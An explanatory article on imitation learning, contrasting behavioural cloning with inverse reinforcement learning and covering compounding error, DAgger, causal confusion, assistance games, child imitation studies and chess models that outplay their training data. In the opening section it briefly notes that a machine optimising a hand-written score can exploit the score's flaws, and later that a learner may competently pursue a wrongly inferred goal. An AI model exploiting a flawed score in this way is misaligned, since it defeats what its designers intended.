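# Imitation learning versus learning from a demonstrator's goals: when can a learner outperform the teacher it observes?

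## What is the difference between copying behaviour and inferring the goal behind it?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of a demonstrator, or teacher, performing it. The demonstrator is usually a person but sometimes another program. Engineers use demonstrations when showing a task is easier than programming it or scoring it with a formula. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) add in their robotics textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, that a machine optimising a hand-written score can exploit flaws in the score, and that a machine learning by experimenting freely can do costly or dangerous things while it learns.

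A learner can copy a demonstrator's behaviour, or it can infer the goal behind that behaviour and pursue it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) divides the field this way. It traces the term "behavioural cloning", meaning copying, to a 1996 paper by Bain and Sammut, and the idea of recovering hidden objectives to Kalman in 1964 and Russell in 1998. The choice matters most when the demonstrator is not especially good at the task, because a learner that copies faithfully will be mediocre too, while one that pursues the demonstrator's goal might do better if it has inferred that goal correctly.

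### The commuter

Take a commuter who drives to work in 30 minutes. Another route, which the commuter does not know about, takes 20. On about one morning in ten the commuter takes a wrong turn and loses ten minutes, so the average drive is 31. And every morning, without exception, the commuter stops for five minutes at a bakery near the office, where the two routes have already merged. (The driving times leave out the stop.)

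A copier that trains on a few hundred of these mornings will take the 30-minute route and stop at the bakery. Depending on its design, it will either reproduce the wrong turn one morning in ten or drop it, because the wrong turn is never the most likely move. It will not find the 20-minute route, since no recorded morning contains it.

A goal-inferring learner treats the same recordings as evidence about what the commuter wants. If it infers that the goal is to reach the office quickly, and it has a map, it takes the 20-minute route and makes no wrong turns. The bakery stop is harder to interpret, because the commuter might like fresh bread and see the stop as half the point of the trip, or might have a bad habit they would be glad to lose. The recordings look identical in both cases. The copier doesn't have to decide between these explanations because it stops at the bakery regardless.

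People can miss better routes for years. Larcom, Rauch and Willems used 20 days of anonymised travel-card records to study a February 2014 strike that closed part of the London Underground and forced many passengers to try new routes. According to the University of Cambridge, they found that about one in 20 of the affected regular commuters kept their new route after the strike ended. Switching was more common where the Tube map distorts distances most, which suggests that these commuters had lacked information rather than simply preferred the slower trip. A learner that assumed they were already choosing their best routes before the strike would have misjudged their preferences.

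### The terms

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the car is and what the traffic is doing. An *action* is something the driver can do there. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. At the confusing junction, the commuter's policy is to turn left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1.

A *reward function* $R(s,a)$ states a goal in numbers, by scoring each state or action. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it is expected to collect:

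$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\,R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\Big]$$

The expectation averages over chance events, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Only the immediate reward matters when $\gamma = 0$, while a minute lost at the end of the trip is as bad as one lost at the start when $\gamma = 1$.

Suppose the commuter gets a reward of −1 for every minute between front door and desk, and a bonus $b$ for arriving with bread. With $\gamma = 1$, the commuter's return is $-36 + b$, from 31 minutes of driving, five at the bakery, and the bonus. The quick route earns $-25 + b$ with the stop and −20 without it. So the stop is worth making exactly when $b$ is greater than 5.

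The *suboptimality gap* is the difference between the best achievable return and the demonstrator's. It measures how much room a learner has to improve, and it depends on what the commuter wants. If $b$ is 8, the gap is 11 minutes' worth of reward. If $b$ is 0, it is 16, because the stop is then wasted time.

*Reinforcement learning* starts from a reward function and looks for a policy with a high return. The learner acts, observes the next state and the reward, adjusts its policy, and tries again. Behavioural cloning uses no reward. Its designers record pairs of states and demonstrated actions, then choose a model, such as a neural network, and a measure of the error between its predicted actions and the recorded ones. They adjust the model until that error is small. This is ordinary supervised prediction, in which the model predicts what the commuter would do in a given state.

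*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined it in 2000 as determining "the reward function being optimized" from measurements of an actor's behaviour over time, as quoted in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A second step then uses reinforcement learning or planning to find a policy that does well on the inferred reward. Gammelli and colleagues class both copying and inverse reinforcement learning as imitation learning, while others use "imitation" only for copying. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing the two methods.

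The word "optimized" in that definition implies that the demonstrator already does the task well, which is a large assumption. Even if it holds, more than one reward can fit the same behaviour, a problem called *reward ambiguity*. Jordan Alexander's 2018 introduction to the subject, The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so "explains" any behaviour. The commuter's daily stop fits $b = 8$ and $b = 80$ equally well. Without the assumption of good performance, it also fits $b = 0$ plus force of habit, so the learner has to tell mistakes from goals as well.

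Ng and Russell's case for inferring the goal, as The Gradient quotes it, was that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the 30-minute road is closed for repairs, the copier has no examples for the streets it must use instead. The reward function still applies there, so a learner with a map can plan a new route. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) makes the same point with a talented Go player as the demonstrator. A cloned player may reach a losing position unlike any in its training games, because the demonstrator never got into one like it. A learner that has inferred the aim of winning can practise from that position until it finds a way to recover.

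A copier needs only recordings, but a learner that infers the goal also needs a map, a simulator or permission to experiment. If it infers the wrong goal, it will pursue that goal competently.

### What "outperform" can mean

Whether a learner *should* depart from its teacher is a separate design decision. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) treats it as a decision that arises for every method, whether the method copies behaviour or infers goals. Once designers allow departures, "better than the demonstrator" can refer to claims of very different strength.

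The weakest standard is beating the average demonstration. A copier that leaves out the wrong turn drives 30 minutes, compared with the commuter's average of 31, so it meets this standard without inferring where the commuter is going or why. According to *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025), most existing methods try to match or exceed the demonstrator in expectation, which is roughly the same standard.

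Beating the best demonstration is harder. It means driving to work in under 30 minutes, which a learner cannot do by copying one commuter's turns. Beating anything the demonstrator *could* do is harder still, and depends on what "could" allows. A commuter who concentrated every morning but never looked at a map could manage 30 minutes. With a map, the same commuter could manage 20, which no learner could beat. A learner who takes 20 minutes therefore outperforms the commuter as they are now, but only equals the same commuter with a map.

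Averages also hide something when the demonstrations differ in quality. A few careless ones drag the average down, and a learner can then beat it while remaining worse than every good demonstration in the set. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, propose a stricter test. List the costs that might matter, for instance minutes, fuel and hard braking. The learner beats a demonstration only if it does no worse on every item:

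$$f_k(\text{learner}) \le f_k(\text{demonstration}) \quad \text{for every cost } k$$

If the demonstrator's total cost is a weighted sum of these items, with no negative weights, the conclusion holds whatever the weights are. The learner does not need to know how much this driver cares about fuel, which may vary between drivers. On a task of moving a computer cursor to a target, Ziebart and colleagues report that their method beat 78% of human demonstrations in this sense. A standard form of inverse reinforcement learning beat 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed bad demonstrations.

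The guarantee covers only the costs on the list. A car that skips the bakery takes less time than the commuter and does no worse on fuel or braking. Whether it has outperformed the commuter depends on whether arriving without bread is among the costs.

Whether the learner has outperformed its teacher depends on whose measure we use. The car that skips the bakery is the best driver if we measure travel time, but if $b$ is large, it serves the commuter poorly. Judged by the reward it inferred for itself, the car will look excellent almost whatever it does, because that is the reward it was optimising. A claim that a learner has outdone its teacher therefore needs a score that did not come from the learner. Games have such a score, but for commuting we would have to ask the commuter. Many demonstrators may not agree on a score either, so Farajzadeh and colleagues compare learner and demonstrators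 across a range of reward functions and look at the full distribution of results, not just the mean.

### Having a goal and serving someone who has it

Even if the learner infers the goal exactly, there is still a choice about what to do with it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that watches a person head for the coffee every morning. Using inverse reinforcement learning, the robot will correctly infer that the person wants coffee. But "we don't want the robot to want coffee!", they write, because the robot should want the person to have it.

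A self-driving car that had adopted the commuter's goal would drive to the bakery even on a morning when the commuter was ill in bed, whereas a car that served the commuter would stay parked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an easy fix, which is to give the machine the objective of maximising reward for this person and let it learn from observation what that reward is. They build this objective into a model in which person and robot act together, now often called an assistance game.

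They raise a second difficulty that they consider harder to fix, which is that an efficient demonstration can be a poor lesson. Someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show the learner where the spare supplies are kept or what happens to a pot left on the heat too long. Similarly, the commuter who drives the usual road every day reveals almost nothing about how they would weigh any other road.

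### Children and chimpanzees

Psychologists have run experiments that distinguish the two kinds of learning in living learners. The cleanest is in *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995). Meltzoff gave 40 children aged 18 months five unfamiliar objects, including a dumbbell that came apart and a box with a buzzer. One group of ten watched an adult perform the intended act on each object. Another ten saw only three failed attempts on each object, in which the adult's hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, for example, or his stick missed the button. Two control groups saw either no demonstration or aimless handling of the objects.

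The children who had seen only failures produced the intended act in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who had seen it done properly and 24% and 20% for the two control groups. The adult had failed in all of his attempts, so these toddlers far outperformed their demonstrator. If they had copied his movements literally, they would have let their hands slip too. Toddlers could also copy literally, as nine children out of ten in the aimless-handling group reproduced at least one of the adult's pointless movements.

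A second experiment, with 60 children and only the dumbbell, tested whether the movements alone were enough to show children what to do. Half the children watched a person fail to pull it apart, and half watched a mechanical device trace the same motions. Afterwards, 60% of those who had watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the device. Meltzoff took this to mean that children of this age attribute goals to people and not to machines. But no group watched the machine succeed, so the result could also mean that toddlers simply learn less from machines.

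The evidence for a subtler kind of inference is weaker. In 2002 Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later 69% of the first group (9 of 13) used their own heads, but only 21% of the second (3 of 14). The researchers concluded that the infants had reasoned that an adult with free hands must have chosen to use her head for some reason, while an adult with full hands had no alternative. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'rational imitation' in 14-month-old infants*, attributed the result to perceptual distraction. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes their replication as showing that a distraction probably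 caused the difference. If something in the scene drew the infants' eyes away from the head movement, they would copy it less without reasoning about the adult's choice. The original finding is also weak evidence because the groups were so small.

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) examines needless steps, so it is the study closest to the bakery example. A demonstrator poked a tool into a hole in the top of a puzzle box, then opened a door at the front and used the tool to fetch a reward. The first step did nothing, because a barrier under the top hole blocked the tool. An observer could see this when the box was clear, but couldn't tell whether the poke was necessary when the box was opaque.

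Six young chimpanzees started with the opaque box and made a median of 59% of their tool insertions into the useless top hole. This fell to 6% when they moved on to the clear box. Six others started with the clear box and mostly ignored the top hole with both boxes (medians of 0% with the clear box and 8% with the opaque one). The 16 children, aged three and four, kept using the top hole. Those who started with the opaque box made 71% of their insertions there, then 80% with the clear box. Those who started with the clear box went from 75% to 80%. They did so even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) reports the same contrast from a different procedure, in which chimpanzees mainly reproduced the result and children often reproduced the action.

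The chimpanzees were therefore more efficient than their teacher, but the children were not. However, reproducing a result by one's own means, which psychologists call emulation, requires less than inferring a goal. The chimpanzees only needed to see that the tool could not reach the food through the top.

The children's behaviour is more puzzling. Horner and Whiten doubt that they failed to understand the box, since children of that age can usually tell which parts of a mechanism matter. They suggest that children attend more closely to what people do, and took the poking as deliberate because the demonstrator repeated it and never marked it as an error. If so, the children did infer a goal, but included the useless step in it. Horner and Whiten compare an earlier study by Want and Harris, in which the demonstrator said "Oops" after the irrelevant action and three-year-olds left it out.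 A commuter who said "oops" after every wrong turn would help a learner in the same way. But people don't say "oops" after acting on a bad habit, so the learner still couldn't tell whether the bakery stop was a habit or part of the goal.

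## How close does a pure copy come to its demonstrator?

A copy that chose every action with exactly the demonstrator's probabilities would earn the demonstrator's return under any reward function, because a policy's return depends only on the policy and the world it acts in. A perfect copy of the commuter would also average 31 minutes of driving and stop at the bakery.

Near-perfect copies stay close. Imagine that the copy and the commuter set out on the same morning in identical cars, with the same traffic and the same luck. Until the copy does something that the commuter would not have done, the two drives are identical and score the same. If the chance of any such departure during the drive is $\delta$, and no two drives can differ in score by more than $R$, then

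$$\left| J(\text{copy}) - J(\text{demonstrator}) \right| \le R\,\delta$$

The inequality limits how much better or worse than its demonstrator the copy can perform. A copy can do better only by acting differently, as the copier that drops the wrong turn does, and a small $\delta$ allows little difference. Most research on copying has focused on the shortfall, which can be much larger than you would expect from a copier's score on held-out recordings.

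### Small mistakes that grow

Suppose a copier learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. On one bend it steers slightly too little and ends up half a metre from the centre of the lane. The driver was never there, so no recording shows the road from that position. The copier's next prediction is less reliable, the car drifts further, and the view becomes even less like the training data. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test examples come from the same source as training examples, but the copier's own actions affect which situations it faces next.

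Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the copier's error rate in situations that the demonstrator encounters, and let the task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{cost}(\text{copy}) \le \text{cost}(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ is the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake, and the other is the maximum number of steps that a single mistake can affect. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the learner can lose up to 10 more points than the demonstrator, out of a possible 100. If each mistake lost one point and had no after-effects, the expected extra loss would be 0.1 points. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the 10-point limit to 40.

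Real tasks can come close to this. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its previous output as input. For the same 100 steps and error rate, the example's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, 47 times as many as the training error would imply.

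More recordings of good performance may not improve a copy. Ross and colleagues trained a simple steering controller on a human player's laps in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, and counted how often the kart fell off. Extra laps did not improve the controller, because they were all very similar and did not teach it to recover from its own errors. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The copy often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where the planner had never been.

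The commuter's wrong turns make the average drive longer, but they also look useful, because only the recordings that include them show how to get back from the wrong road.

### Asking about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues address this problem with an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a policy by behavioural cloning on the demonstrator's recordings. Then the learner performs the task itself, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken there. DAgger adds these labelled situations to the existing data, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats the process. In early rounds the demonstrator can take some of the actions, so that a clumsy first policy doesn't fill the data with situations that later versions won't reach. At the end, the designers keep the version that performs best in validation.

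The guarantee replaces $T^2\varepsilon$ with $uT\varepsilon$, plus a constant that does not grow with $T$. Here $u$ is the most points the learner can lose from one wrong action if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If that loss is never more than 3 points, the main term for the earlier example falls from 10 to 0.3. On a cliff road, where the demonstrator cannot recover from one bad turn, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. The error rate also has to stay low across all the situations that the learner's successive versions reach, which is harder than keeping it low on the demonstrator's own laps.

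In the kart game, after 15 training rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the track. In Mario, its best version travelled an average of 3,030 units in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The plain copy did worse, and its performance stagnated as the planner supplied more data.

DAgger needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the machine's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so experts struggle to give useful corrections. The HG-DAgger variant lets the expert decide when to take over. *Physical AI* (2026), a robotics survey, adds that corrections help only when they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

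Language models have the same problem because they train on other people's text but must continue their own when in use. One remedy, on-policy distillation, closely resembles DAgger. As *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes it, a student model writes a passage and a teacher model supplies the training targets at each point.

### When plain copying is enough

The quadratic penalty depends partly on what we hold fixed. In 2024 Foster and colleagues proved a limit for behavioural cloning that does not grow with the number of steps, provided that the total available reward stays the same. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, restate it for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a learner choosing among $B$ candidate policies, one of which is exactly the demonstrator's. After $N$ complete recordings, the shortfall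 is at most roughly

$$\frac{R \log B}{N}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The argument is easiest to follow if each recording counts as one example. A candidate policy that often departs from the demonstrator is unlikely to agree with every step of every recording. With a million candidates, $\log B$ is about 14, so after 1,400 recordings a candidate that still agrees with all of them will probably depart on no more than about one new drive in 100. That one in 100 is the $\delta$ from the start of the section.

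Ross and Bagnell's bound remains correct. It is stated for a given error rate per step, whereas the newer analysis is for a given number of recordings. A recording of a longer drive contains more examples, which can lower the error rate per step.

Foster and colleagues also showed that no interactive method can improve on cloning in general when data is counted in whole recordings. Li and Zhang instead count individual labelled states. Their version of DAgger asks for about one label per round, and it has a better guarantee than cloning when the ratio of a live label's cost to a recorded label's cost is much less than $R/\mu$, where $R$ is the total reward available and $\mu$ is the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. If a task offers 1,000 points and a mistake loses 10, live labels can cost many times more than recorded ones and still be worth buying, as long as the ratio stays well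 below 100. On four simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps each, their method matched or beat cloning on several with half as many labels, although it gained less on the easier tasks. The demonstrators were trained neural networks, so these results give little indication of how much a person's time would cost.

### Steering angles and small networks

Foster and colleagues' argument requires the copier to match the demonstrator's action exactly. That is possible for "turn left" but not for a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a copier can get arbitrarily close to such actions on average and still almost never match one exactly, so the earlier guarantees give no useful bound on its performance.

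A pure copy's error can grow much faster than the square of the number of steps, $T$. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. Even so, any copier that produces a similarly smooth and predictable policy can suffer an error that grows at least in proportion to $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

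In the proof, a learner faces one of two systems, each with its own demonstrator, and has too little data to tell which. Each demonstrator's corrections stabilise its own system but destabilise the other. A learner that did nothing would be safe, since both systems settle by themselves, but it would not be imitating anyone. A learner that imitates well on the recordings risks applying the wrong corrections. In the simulations, doing nothing eventually produced smaller errors than any of the trained policies.

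The result also covers inverse reinforcement learning when the learner can't interact with the world after receiving the recordings, so inferring the goal doesn't solve the problem by itself. Some more complicated policies do avoid this problem. Robotics engineers often have a policy commit to several actions at a time, or use diffusion models, which generate varied actions by gradually refining random noise. Both reduced the error in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations. Plain cloning is also enough if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, which again favours a demonstrator who wanders a little. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

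Exact copying also fails when the learner is too limited to represent the demonstrator's policy, for example when a small network copies a large one. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, argue that this is where interaction has an advantage that cloning can't match. They start from a standard identity:

$$J(\pi_D) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\left[\sum_a \big(\pi_D(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, Q_D(s,a)\right]$$

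Here $\pi_D$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\pi$ is the learner's, and the average runs over the states that the learner reaches at each step. The value $Q_D(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_D$. If the policies are identical, every term is zero. If they differ only in how they choose between actions of equal value, the expected total reward is the same. If the learner favours actions with higher values than the demonstrator's choices, its expected total reward is higher than the demonstrator's.

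A commuter might choose arbitrarily between two equally fast lanes. A learner that copies the commuter has to model that arbitrary choice, while one that models values only has to learn that the lanes are equally good. Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, has no access to the rewards. It queries the demonstrator for actions in states the learner has reached, finds the candidate value function under which the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator, and adjusts the learner's policy to close that gap.

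In four simulated control tasks, the demonstrator was a network with two layers of 64 units each. Cloning and DAgger both did well when the learner was the same size, but did worse as Viano and colleagues shrank it to as few as two units per layer. OVI did best at every size. In a separate artificial task, OVI approached the demonstrator's return while its behaviour stayed as different from the demonstrator's as before, so it is not a pure copier. Viano and colleagues also proved that recordings alone cannot generally provide this benefit. Without interaction, a learner that can represent only the demonstrator's values may need more recordings as the number of possible states grows.

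### A demonstrator who sees more than the learner

So far the learner has seen everything that the demonstrator acts on. Suppose instead that the commuter listens to traffic reports, which the recordings leave out. On one morning in five, a jam stretches the usual 30-minute drive to 60 minutes, and the commuter takes a 40-minute detour. Ignoring wrong turns, the commuter averages 32 minutes. A copier that sees only the road ahead at the junction can learn how often the commuter takes the detour, but not when. If it takes the detour at random a fifth of the time, it averages 36.8 minutes. If it always makes the commuter's more common choice, the usual route, it averages 36.

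Neither more recordings nor DAgger will remove this shortfall, because the demonstrator's answers still depend on a report the learner can't hear. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) studies this problem, in which an expert knows things the data do not record. One remedy is to let the policy use the history of the trip, since slow traffic at earlier junctions might reveal the jam before the car reaches the turning. But history can also contain misleading patterns, caused by hidden factors that affect both what the learner sees and what the expert does. Shao uses methods from causal inference to separate the useful information from these patterns, and proves limits on how far the resulting copy can fall short.

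Giving a copier more information can make it perform worse. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A copier that can see the light may learn to brake only when it is on. This rule predicts the recorded driving well, because the light stays on throughout each long press of the pedal. It fails on the road because the light doesn't come on until the copier brakes. A copier that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians in front of the car instead, and drives better.

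De Haan and colleagues tested this by showing copiers the demonstrator's previous action, in tasks that included a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. These copiers needed many more demonstrations than copiers that didn't see it, or failed completely. In Pong they played worse even though they predicted held-out recordings more accurately. De Haan and colleagues also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in Grand Theft Auto V, where a copier that saw the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one that didn't. But it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

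De Haan and colleagues propose training one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then testing which subset works. The test can use the total reward from each attempt or the demonstrator's answers in states where the candidate policies disagree most. With rewards, the method recovered most of the lost performance on two simple control tasks within tens of attempts. Asking the demonstrator also helped on those tasks but did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that agreement with an expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. The more successful version therefore needed rewards, which a pure copier does not receive.

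Later researchers have tried to fix causal confusion without rewards. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets policies that repeat their last action, using recordings alone. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human demonstrator looked to steer the copier towards the relevant parts of the scene. But according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that a fix for one form of causal confusion transfers to another. In the robot controller it analyses, copying part of the input exactly solves the training problem, so no amount of extra data would remove the shortcut. The general remedy it identifies is to keep asking the demonstrator during training, as DAgger does, but this takes a lot of the demonstrator's time.

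## When does a copy beat everyone it copied?

A learner that copies one teacher can only leave out that teacher's occasional mistakes, like the commuter's wrong turn. A learner trained on a large collection of human behaviour copies thousands or millions of people, who make different mistakes. It can sometimes score higher than any one of them, even though it is never told the score. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Transcendence* and worked out conditions under which it happens.

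They start with $k$ demonstrators, whom they call experts even when they are weak. Expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to input $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. Each training example comes from an expert picked at random, and all the experts face the same mix of inputs. A learner with unlimited data, and no limit on what it can represent, ends up predicting the average of the experts:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

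Write $R(f)$ for the average reward that a policy $f$ earns on a set of test inputs. Transcendence means that the learner's policy earns more than the best expert's:

$$R(\text{learner}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The comparison is between averages, so a learner can transcend a group of chess players without ever playing a move as good as the best one anyone in the group has played.

### Sampling from the crowd, or taking its favourite answer

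Suppose the learner samples, which means giving each answer exactly as often as $\bar f$ predicts. It then behaves as if it picked an expert at random for every question and did whatever that expert would do. Its reward is the average of the experts' rewards:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A perfect copy of a crowd performs at the crowd's average, so it never beats the crowd's best member (Zhang and colleagues, Proposition 1).

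A learner that always chooses the most likely answer can outperform the demonstrator it copied. For example, a chess player might know the best of ten legal moves but pick at random from all ten on 30% of turns. A random pick lands on the best move one time in ten, so this player makes the best move 73% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. A learner that samples moves at these rates will also make the best move 73% of the time, while one that always chooses the most likely move will make it every time.

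Engineers move between these two behaviours by adjusting the *temperature*, $\tau$. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature near zero puts almost all the probability on the most likely answer. For the player above, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the best move from 73% to 98.5%. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit as the temperature approaches zero. They prove that the learner beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would beat that expert.

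When a learner copies several experts, picking the most likely answer amounts to taking a majority vote. Suppose three judges decide yes-or-no cases, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in $0.6^3 = 21.6\%$ of cases, and exactly two are right in $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 43.2\%$, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A learner that sampled its answers would follow one judge at random and be right 60% of the time. With 11 such judges, the majority would be right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

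The experts don't need to be right most of the time. Zhang and colleagues consider specialists who always answer correctly in their own area and guess everywhere else. With five specialists, five equally common areas and ten possible answers, each specialist gets 28% of questions right: the 20% in their own area and a tenth of the rest. On any given question, one specialist knows the answer and the other four guess. Their average therefore gives the right answer a probability of 28% and each wrong answer 8%, so a learner that always picks the most probable answer gets every question right.

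### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where a player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses. Their data came from Lichess, a free chess website, which recorded about a billion games between January and October 2023. For each model, they kept only games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

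Each model, called a ChessFormer, played 100 games against each of three strength levels of the chess program Stockfish. It lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. To put the results on the same scale as the human ratings, Zhang and colleagues had the three Stockfish levels play several hundred games on Lichess against programs with known ratings.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at ratings of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though elsewhere in the paper the first is closer to 1450. As the theory predicts, they passed their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not pass its cap at any temperature.

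A jump from 1000 to around 1450 or 1500 is large. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reported a mean rating of 1525 among the site's players, with only 5% below 1000. If the spread was similar three years later, the model learned from roughly the weakest twentieth of players and reached a nearly average rating. The ratings are approximate because they rely on a chain of comparisons from people to programs to Stockfish to the model, but the uncertainty in Stockfish's own ratings was only about 45 to 60 points.

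To find the source of the improvement, the researchers took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 played against the weakest Stockfish. At every turn, they compared its near-zero-temperature move with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1 from the same position, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

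Most positions improved little and a few improved a lot. This fits a familiar pattern in weak play, where someone plays reasonably for a while and then makes one blunder that decides the game. If most players at that level would have avoided that blunder, the vote removes it.

### Why the third model failed

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity in the data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. A vote among 1000-rated players can recover the better play because their mistakes are spread across different moves. Removing the random mistakes of 1500-rated players leaves play that is not much better than their own.

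They looked for this in the games by measuring how much players' choices varied in the same position. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. Variety fell as the cap rose, which they had predicted.

This is only modest support. It rests on three datasets and on positions that came up more than 100 times. That leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. The measure also counts variety among equally good moves, which voting can't improve on. And a small network that plays without the board as input may have difficulty getting far above 1500, whatever its training data.

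A simulation in the same paper tests the idea more directly, because the researchers controlled how much the experts differed. Five artificial experts sorted random points into ten classes, each using its own distorted version of the correct rule. A simple learner trained on their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. They did not compare the models' scores with those of the people who wrote the training text, so the result shows that removing noise helps, but not that the models outperformed those people.

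### Maia and the mistakes that survive a vote

Chess researchers saw this effect before it had a name. In 2020 McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's team released Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human moves. Each was trained on 12 million games by players in one narrow rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. The Maia networks matched at most about 53% of human moves, compared with 41% for Stockfish and 46% for Leela, a strong program that learned by playing against itself.

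Each Maia plays the move it assigns the highest probability, which is the same as a temperature of zero. The team wanted human-like opponents at set levels, but every Maia played above the level of its training games. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that playing the 1100 version is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who average out each other's idiosyncratic mistakes.

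Maia still makes many human-like blunders. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind the project, reports that human blunders are partly predictable. When a person makes a terrible move, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. Random blunders would be much harder to predict, because a typical position offers dozens of legal moves. This contradicted the group's earlier idea that human play might be a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with weaker players blundering more often. In one position that Anderson and colleagues describe, the networks predict that players keep choosing a tempting but bad pawn move until they are rated around 1500, so a committee of 1200-rated players would vote for it.

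A majority vote can't correct mistakes that all the voters share. Suppose the three judges all learned from the same outdated textbook and are wrong about the same 40% of cases. Their majority is then right 60% of the time, the same as each judge alone, and adding a hundred more judges who learned from that textbook would not improve its accuracy.

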